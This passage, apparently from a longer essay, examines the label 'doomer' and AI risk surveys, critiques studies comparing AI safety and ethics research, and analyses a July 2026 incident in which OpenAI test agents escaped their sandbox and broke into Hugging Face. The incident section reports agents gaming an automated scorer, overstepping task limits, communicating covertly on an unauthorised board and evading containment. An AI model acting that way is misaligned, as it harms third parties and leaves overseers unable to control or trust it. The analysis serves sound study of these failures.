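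Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. He puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so competition will stop any one AI from taking over. He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body in favour of silicon. Many people would call that extinction. Narayanan would therefore answer 0% to a poll about "doom", but might answer 5% if the poll asked about the end of biological humans.

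### A median of 5%

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. It asked one group how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%.

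Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. The higher median for loss of control suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate, and that mentioning a way for the disaster to happen made it seem more plausible. Both questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so neither median is an estimate of extinction alone. The answers are about three years old, and researchers may have changed their minds.

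The survey is compatible with some reports that seem to contradict it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. A researcher can hold that view and still give a 5% chance of catastrophe at some point in the future. Neither finding shows whether she would support a halt.

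### Pinker and Alexander

Since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted that AI will destroy humanity. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, who had written in 2023 about how much of a doomer he was, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". They argued in writing instead.

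Alexander holds a moderate version of some of the five beliefs. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that in June he put the chance of extinction at 20%, down from about 33% in 2023. He wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. So he thinks extinction is possible but less likely than not, and that people can do something about it. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in Rand's voice, finds that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

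Pinker's first argument is that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, which rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, some of the disasters people imagine are impossible because they would require a machine that can do anything. Others may be further away, because even a brilliant machine has to wait for the results of its experiments.

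Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument requires only that this progress continue until AI overtakes people. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also mentioned a joke paper arguing that no machine can be larger than a human because objects are big in some ways and small in others. The word "bigger" is vague when comparing a tall, thin person with a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is still bigger than either.

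Alexander has the stronger argument here, at least on whether AI can become more capable in general. He recalled that in 2022 he and Pinker had argued over whether larger models would stop failing at very simple arithmetic, and the next model stopped failing at it. According to ITHome, Pinker has admitted that he underestimated what language models would be able to do. But this argument is only about ability. Narayanan agrees that AI is advancing very fast and still puts the probability of doom at zero, so Alexander needs further reasons to reach 20%.

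Pinker's second argument is that these scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. This affects whether extinction is probable, because a very capable machine may have no wish to harm anyone. In the best-known scenario, which he calls preposterous, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

In an earlier debate, he had mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter on *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* thought he had misunderstood his opponents, and others suggested he hadn't read about instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a machine might seek them without wanting power for its own sake.

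In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal sees the attack on Hugging Face as a mild example. OpenAI's agents broke the law to complete a task, without any malice towards the company they attacked. This supports the commenter, but breaking into a company's computers is far from killing everyone.

Pinker has also attacked the reasoning behind the forecasts. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who fear extinction of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". If a disaster requires five things to happen, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, its chance is about 3%. Someone who fears AI could reply that there are several routes to disaster, and that five independent routes with a 3% chance each give about a 14% chance of at least one happening.

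Robbins reports that in the 2026 exchange he called Alexander's numbers "moods with decimal points". This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 20% as a measurement. But it applies to very small numbers too, so it can't show that extinction is unlikely. It also matters less to people like Anna, who would want a halt whether the chance was 5% or 10%.

Pinker (2026), in his long rejoinder *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also disputes the belief that the danger is near. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast with an ending in which AI exterminates humanity. In late November 2026, Pinker pointed out that 2027, which the forecasters had considered the most likely year, was about six weeks away. He added that their median dates were later and that Alexander had given no dates for extinction. But in the passage Pinker quotes, the killing takes place in mid-2030. A quiet 2027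 would suggest that the forecasters had expected powerful AI too soon, but it would be little evidence about whether such an AI would be dangerous.

According to ITHome, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He thinks doomsday scenarios don't help with any of this. His proposal would be a good answer to a fatalist, but Alexander isn't one. It is also an alternative to a halt, but it doesn't show that development should continue at its present speed, because someone could want all of Pinker's safeguards and think that engineers need more time to build them.

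### Keeping the word or replacing it

The best reason to keep the word "doomer" is that it may refer to a real group of people who share several beliefs. One LessWrong commenter used it for a cluster of views common at MIRI, and objected that "AI pessimist" would cover only one of those views. Another reported that people in some AI safety offices in Berkeley used "doomer" without meaning it as an insult. A third argued that somebody will name any group that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme.

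An organised movement does exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who make online videos, and a fund at the Future of Life Institute that planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. But the campaigners disagree about policy. Some want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others want the public to realise that time to act may be running out. Campaigners who have the same donors and go to the same parties may not hold all five beliefs.

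The main objection to the word is that it turns a belief into an identity, which makes it easier to judge an argument by who makes it. Singal complains that critics dismiss concern about AI because many of the people who share it belong to odd subcultures and have unconventional private lives. A group name also makes it easier to blame the whole group for one person's actions. Shapira writes in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs* that people worried about extinction were accused of calling for violence after the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house. Shapira belongs to PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum the suspect had joined.

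The label also comes mostly from opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have called the AI safety community "doomers". Used this way, the word covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down advanced AI development, and a researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely but wants stricter testing.

People have proposed several substitutes for "doomer", but none has caught on. "AI pessimist" also describes Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are scathing about both the industry and the talk of extinction. "AI optimist" is no clearer, since it could describe someone who expects a treaty to stop superintelligence or someone who would be glad to see AI replace humanity. "AI notkilleveryoneism" specifies the outcome its supporters want to avoid, but it is probably too informal for politicians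 to use. Nevin Freeman looked for an alternative and settled on "AI prepper", which suggests a survivalist.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, divided people by their risk estimates instead. He suggested "AGI risk fractionalist" for anyone below 2%, "AGI-wary" for about 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80% and "AGI-grim" for anyone above 80%. He proposed separate terms for views on whether and when to build AGI. His scheme would distinguish Anna, who is wary, from Ben, who is alarmed, regardless of the policies they favor. But people would have to learn the terms and know each other's estimates before using them, and critics who want a short word for their opponents have little reason to do that.

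### Testing for a cluster

Casper and Narayanan show that a person can hold some of the five beliefs without the others, but their combinations of views may be rare. If most people who think extinction is likely also think it is near and want a halt, then "doomer" is a reasonable summary of what they believe, even if it is rude.

A survey could test whether the five beliefs go together by asking each person about all of them separately. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 respondents put the chance of extinction above 10%, and 300 want a halt. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 90 people would hold both. If 250 people held both, either belief would be a good predictor of the other. The researchers could repeat this comparison for every pair of beliefs. They would need to sample AI researchers and the general public as well as LessWrong users, because the beliefs might go together only among LessWrong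 users.

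## Whether the labels correspond to different research

Two teams can use different words for the same work. One might build a filter that stops a chatbot from producing racist abuse and call it a safety filter, while the other builds much the same thing and calls it content moderation. Sorting their papers by vocabulary would put the teams in different fields. Several researchers have tried to measure how well the labels match the work, mostly by comparing AI safety with AI ethics, but much of their evidence has this problem.

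### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who collaborates with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. They counted papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They scored authors the same way, based on all their papers together.

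Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category. If people chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%, because the two groups are roughly equal in size. They conclude that the divide between safety and ethics is structural and not merely rhetorical.

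The keywords make this hard to judge. "Explainability" and "honesty" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "misinformation" are on the ethics list. A paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as either, depending on which word it used. In a test on 225 papers whose subjects were already known, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41%. The ethics keywords caught 80% of the ethics papers, with a false positive rate of 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined whether a paper counted as safety or ethics.

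The labels given to authors have a worse problem. A paper's keywords count towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so a pure safety author can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, whatever the two of them work on. If researchers chose the topic of every paper by tossing a coin, two who had written two papers each, one of them together, would each have an even chance of counting as pure, because the other paper would match the shared one half the time. Whenever both were pure, they would be on the same side. The pure authors would therefore look perfectly segregated even though none of the researchers preferred either topic.

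Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among the authors and found significantly less separation. But shuffling also breaks the connection between co-authors and the paper they share, so it can't detect this problem. They could have classified each author using only papers written without the co-author in question.

Mixed authors made up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, or 51%, so it also matters how the paper classified them. It reports that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stayed within the group. For every 100 links between the two groups, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stayed within a group. This matches the paper's overall figure exactly and leaves no links for a third group, so the paper presumably put each mixed author on the side he or she leaned towards. If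 so, many of the people behind the 83.1% had used both vocabularies, though with keywords this loose, some of them may have been specialists.

Roytburg and Miller say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

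Their measure of distance calls for similar caution. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher. Ethics research seems to be scattered among many small groups, so some of the distance between the fields may not result from a quarrel.

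The two fields are probably somewhat separate socially, since they have different conferences and many researchers describe a divide. This study doesn't show how large the separation is. It also leaves out journals, preprints and online forums, where people may collaborate differently.

### What the papers are about

People who never work together can still study the same problems. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, which supports their argument for a broad meaning of AI safety, covers 383 papers. They found 2,666 papers by searching two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023, and another 117 by looking for work related to 11 influential papers. They kept only papers whose stated motivation included the need for safe AI and that were useful beyond one narrow application.

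The review sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a model that makes mistakes because people mislabelled its training data. The second largest dealt with the lack of monitoring, including how hard it is to see what goes on inside a model. The fourth largest included work on agents whose goals differ from what people want. The smallest contained the papers that directly discuss extinction, along with work on machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that "only a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete remedies.

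These proportions partly reflect the review's search, which used words like "robust" and left out forums. As Critch and Krueger noticed, researchers often explain such work in terms of smaller problems, so a paper may not mention extinction even if its authors have it in mind. The review is therefore good evidence of what people publish under these words, but not of why they do the research.

The same two researchers later compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, all from before July 2025, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). The ethics papers all came from two conferences. The safety papers were the 383 they already had, plus papers from individual researchers and from 35 organisations, such as Anthropic and MIRI. Misspecification, a category that includes poor modelling choices and faulty benchmarks, replaced noise and outliers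 as the most common risk. What safety researchers appear to study evidently depends on which papers are sampled.

One of the two read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned it up to three categories. In one round, the categories had to come from the list for the paper's own field. In another, they could come from either list, so an ethics paper could be assigned a "safety" category.

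This revealed seven areas of risk that both fields study, including models that nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Both also look for ways to learn what people value and build it into a machine, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call perhaps the most striking overlap in methods. But only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers or to people who can't appeal against an automated decision, while only safety researchers paid much attention to AIs that improve themselves or to models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involved affected people in their research, which safety researchers hardly ever did.

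Safety and ethics researchers may want different things from the answer even when they study the same problem. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool in one city and moves it to another, where its accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Using the same tool and data, a safety researcher might report that figure, while an ethics researcher might report that accuracy fell to 88% for men and 72% for women, which averages 80% if there are equal numbers of each. Ethics researchers also tend to want explanations of AI systems so that somebody can be held to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations in order to prevent failures.

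The language of the two sets of papers has grown more alike over the years, mainly because the wording of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields may be converging, but warn that AI writing tools may simply be making everyone's prose more uniform.

This study also has weaknesses. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. An abstract can easily reveal its field. The two researchers also divided the papers into safety and ethics, and drew up a separate list of risks for each, before comparing them. They left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, which tries to combine the two, so they may have underestimated the overlap.

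### Safety tests and capability tests

Labels can also mislead people about tests. When a company reports that a new model scores higher on a safety benchmark, the model may be safer, or it may only be more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to tell which. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first reduced each model's capability to a single number. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and w is the list of weights, the capability scores are c = Bw. The capability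 scores account for 71% of the variation in the test scores.

Ren and colleagues then compared how models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety test that correlates with capability that strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They counted anything below 0.4 as low.

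In this table, a higher score on every test means a safer model.

| Test | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understand long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers people prefer (used as a test of alignment) | 0.79 |
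| Discrim-Eval | Treat people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resist prompts people wrote to get round its rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, and that a benchmark's name was a poor guide to whether it did. More capable models were better at recognising moral judgements but more prone to flattery. Even two standard formulas for scoring whether a model is appropriately confident had very different correlations with accuracy, 0.20 and 0.96. Ren and colleagues partly blame this confusion on what psychologists call the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names.

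The alignment tests behaved much more like capability tests than the bias tests did. This makes sense if "alignment" has its product sense, which Krueger distinguishes from a model's actual aims. MT-Bench measures how good a model's answers are, and a more capable model usually gives better answers whatever its aims. Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the theory behind alignment research is counterproductive. They showed that popular tests fail to isolate a model's aims, which the theory is about, but that isn't evidence that aims and abilities are the same.

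A high correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a test has nothing to do with safety. Newer cars may have both stronger engines and better brakes, but brakes are still a safety feature. The correlation only means that a developer can't cite the score as proof of special work on safety. A strongly negative correlation also ties a test to capability. The weapons test's correlation of −0.88 is about as strong as QuALITY's 0.89, although Ren and colleagues consider the weapons test hard to misuse for publicity because better models score worse on it.

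The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and mostly answered questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on tests designed for agents. These included AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when asked; R-Judge, which measures whether a model can tell from the record of an agent's actions if they were unsafe; and InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in what it reads.

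The three tests ranked the same 18 models quite differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B may have scored well partly because it is less capable, though Mistral-Nemo, another weak model, did badly.

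Wang and colleagues also found that a program could do well on R-Judge by calling every record unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the program flags). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so this program has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

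R-Judge's correlation with a standard knowledge test depended on the scoring method. It was 0.71 when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but 0.16 when only the safe ones counted. A small sample also gave a misleading result. With seven models, AgentHarm and the safe half of R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. Each model ran only once on each test, and the paper describes all its analyses as exploratory.

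Other recent work treats safety and capability as partly separate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, finds that the two have improved together only to some extent, and that training aimed at safety has improved safety more than general progress would predict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-2 but may be less safe, because it could help design a weapon.

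Researchers disagree about which tests belong under which label. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help people learn to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues therefore listed it among the safety tests, and found a correlation of 0.78 between its scores and capability. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used it to measure knowledge.

### What experts have heard of

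The labels might also reflect what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and whether they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Many respondents didn't know the safety terms. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field says in his abstract that just 21% "had heard of" it, but in his results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew the terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the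 rest.

Field suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Field also had respondents read a short article, either a warning about AI or an ordinary news story, and their opinions barely changed.

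The sample is another problem. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and about 10% answered, so those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Only 9.3% of the respondents were safety researchers. The nine averages he reports for them are all whole numbers divided by seven, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. On average, they disagreed so strongly with the statement about turning AIs off that none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 25 or so people who knew scalable oversight, about 22% of the others who knew it agreed, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

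People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although few of them worked on AI safety. A critic who called anyone with that concern a "doomer" would be applying the word to most of Field's sample, including many people who know little about alignment research.

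### Sorting the work without the labels

The labels "safety" and "ethics" probably separate people, though less sharply than the 83.1% figure suggests. They also separate problems at the extremes, such as self-improving AI (safety) and workers' right to appeal against a machine's decision (ethics). In interpretability, benchmarks and the study of human values, researchers under both labels often use the same methods on the same targets and differ only in the reasons they give for the work. Popular tests of "alignment" have largely measured "capability", although those two should be easier to tell apart.

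All of this evidence depends on first sorting the papers, people or tests by label. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closest to avoiding this in 2026, when they let a paper from one field receive a category from the other. A better study would start with a random sample of all AI research, including preprints and forum posts, without searching for words like "safe" or "fair". Researchers would remove the authors' names and the place of publication, and rewrite each summary in neutral terms, so that both "safety filter" and "content moderation" became "software that blocks some outputs".

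Two or more readers would then record, for every paper, what could go wrong, who would be hurt, and whether the cause was a wrong goal, a mistake, an attack or a deliberate choice by the AI's owner. They would also note the paper's method, such as an experiment on a model, a mathematical proof or interviews with the people affected. The researchers would group the papers by these answers and only then check which label each paper used.

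If half of the papers used each label, someone guessing a paper's label without knowing anything about it would be right 50% of the time. If knowing the paper's method and target raised that to 95%, the labels would correspond to different research. If accuracy rose only to 55%, the labels would indicate little more than group allegiance. The researchers could test the method and the target separately, because the labels might predict one and not the other.

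They could then look at co-authorship within a single group of papers. Suppose 200 researchers study how to explain a model's decisions, and half call this work safety and half call it ethics. If they ignored the labels when choosing co-authors, about half of the pairs of co-authors would include one person from each group. If only one pair in ten did, the labels would be separating people who do the same work.

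## One incident described as an alignment, safety, security and reliability failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. People have called this a failure of alignment, security, governance and basic engineering. They mostly agree on the facts, so their choice of term mainly reflects whom they blame and what they would fix.

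### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into a piece of software by using a particular flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing such work. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct access to the internet.

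The trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

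By the next day, agents had found new ways to exchange notes and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, while Singal writes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

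OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

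The investigators agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, although it was one of the models involved. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but it can't show whether training or containment was more to blame.

### An alignment failure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied its technical report, listed four kinds of misaligned behaviour by the agents: cheating to get higher scores, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

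The agents' instructions strongly support this description. They limited each agent to the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. METR found that many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records, METR found at most six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, and none that tried. This is a failure of intent alignment, unlike the mistake made by Christiano's assistant, which bought apples because it was wrong about what its user liked.

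Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, disagrees, calling the breach "a model doing exactly what it was told". The model broke its written instructions, but her description is closer to the truth about its training. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards for cheating. One was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but it got access to the original and copied it. Such cheating became more common during a training run, so the agents had learned from the rewards to do something their instructions forbade.

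OpenAI emphasises agents looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, an AI judged that about 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% were looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI was using to measure their skill.

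Under this description, the fault lies with the training process and the people who designed it. OpenAI's remedy is to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

### A security failure

OpenAI (2026) first announced its involvement on 21 July under the heading "Security", and called the event a "security incident". On this view, the agents' goals matter less than why OpenAI's containment and monitoring didn't stop them. The sandbox depended on software with flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had systems that monitor models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed the warnings OpenAI failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*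 (2026) put that criticism in its title.

The blame falls on the people who built and monitored the test environment. Some might also fall on the makers of the flawed software and on Hugging Face users who had left their credentials exposed online. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that nobody can list everything a capable model might try, so companies should stop relying on predictions of its behaviour and enforce a boundary from outside the model.

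The same organisation describes a second problem. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. This made the victim less secure, even though AI companies count such filters as a safety feature.

### A reliability failure

Few people have called the breach a reliability failure, though Pan and colleagues use that term for the recent escapes from test environments, and LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes is similar. The best evidence for calling it one concerns the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into using the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board,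 so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

The scoring was faulty too. ExploitGym is meant to check that an agent has the right flag and that it used the intended flaw to get it, but OpenAI's version checked only the flag. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. They had read about the second check, however, and spent days trying to get around it. If they had submitted their flags, they would have passed, and OpenAI would have overestimated their skill. The test would therefore have been an unreliable measure of skill even if every agent had stayed in its sandbox.

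In this description, the people who built and maintained the test are at fault. METR says in their defence that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable, so the impossible tasks were an honest mistake. The remedy would be to find and remove such tasks, add the missing check and give agents a way to report that a task can't be done.

### A system safety failure

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in an interview described by the AI Now Institute that the company had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the breach. She thinks stories about models going rogue wrongly attribute intentions to them, which lets OpenAI escape responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

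Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint to The National (2026). He said that if a chemical company's product ate through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood, people would demand accountability instead of marvelling at the chemical. Khlaaf and Chaudhry blame the same people for the incident, although Khlaaf criticises the focus on existential risk, one of the institute's main concerns. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, published by the security company Recorded Future, also attributes responsibility to management.

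OpenAI had combined very persistent models, reduced safeguards, a service that all the agents could reach, and tasks that might be impossible. Any one of these might have been tolerable, but together they were a hazard. It also failed to connect what its staff knew. A team had seen agents using a message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security incident, repaired the service and let the tests resume.

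OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". This is some of the best evidence that the vocabulary has practical effects. A team looking for a break-in repaired a server, but the agents still tended to work around obstacles. However, OpenAI doesn't say that the label caused the mistake, and poor communication between teams could explain it just as well.

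A system safety engineer would want OpenAI to analyse the hazards before a test and decide who can stop it. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, also suggests reassessing the risk whenever a long-running agent gains a new ability, because the risk may change within a day. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

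### Had OpenAI fixed only one problem

One way to compare the four descriptions is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if only one thing had been different.

If every agent had stopped once its task proved impossible, none would have attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. A lone attacker would probably have done less damage, since METR found that the group achieved things no single agent was likely to manage.

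OpenAI has also tested a partial fix, which was to give models the standing instructions and supporting software it uses in its products. This reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure by as much as a hundredfold. The company seems unsure how to classify the result. Its technical report lists it among the lessons for alignment, while a post it published the same day puts it under safeguards, as a factor "aside from misalignment".

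If the sandbox had contained the agents, they would have kept cheating inside it, but Hugging Face would have been unharmed. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the claim relies partly on hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff had let the run continue.

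The July breach would have been much less likely if every task had been possible, because most of the agents on the message board had started with tasks nobody had solved. It might still have happened, since agents can also get stuck on tasks that are possible but hard. OpenAI could have removed much of the motive by telling agents that a flag was enough to pass, but this would have ruined the test.

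Stopping the run in June, or refusing to restart it in July, would also have prevented the breach. But the system safety description passes this counterfactual test too easily, because "adequate constraints" can mean whatever would have prevented the harm. To learn anything from the test, one has to name a particular constraint and ask whether a careful engineer would have required it beforehand. Khlaaf's case is strongest for rules about who can stop a run, because OpenAI needed those rules whether or not it knew about the flaws in its software.

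Each fix would therefore probably have prevented this breach or made it much less likely, as is common in accidents with several causes. So showing that one description is true does not refute another.

### What the breach says about doomers

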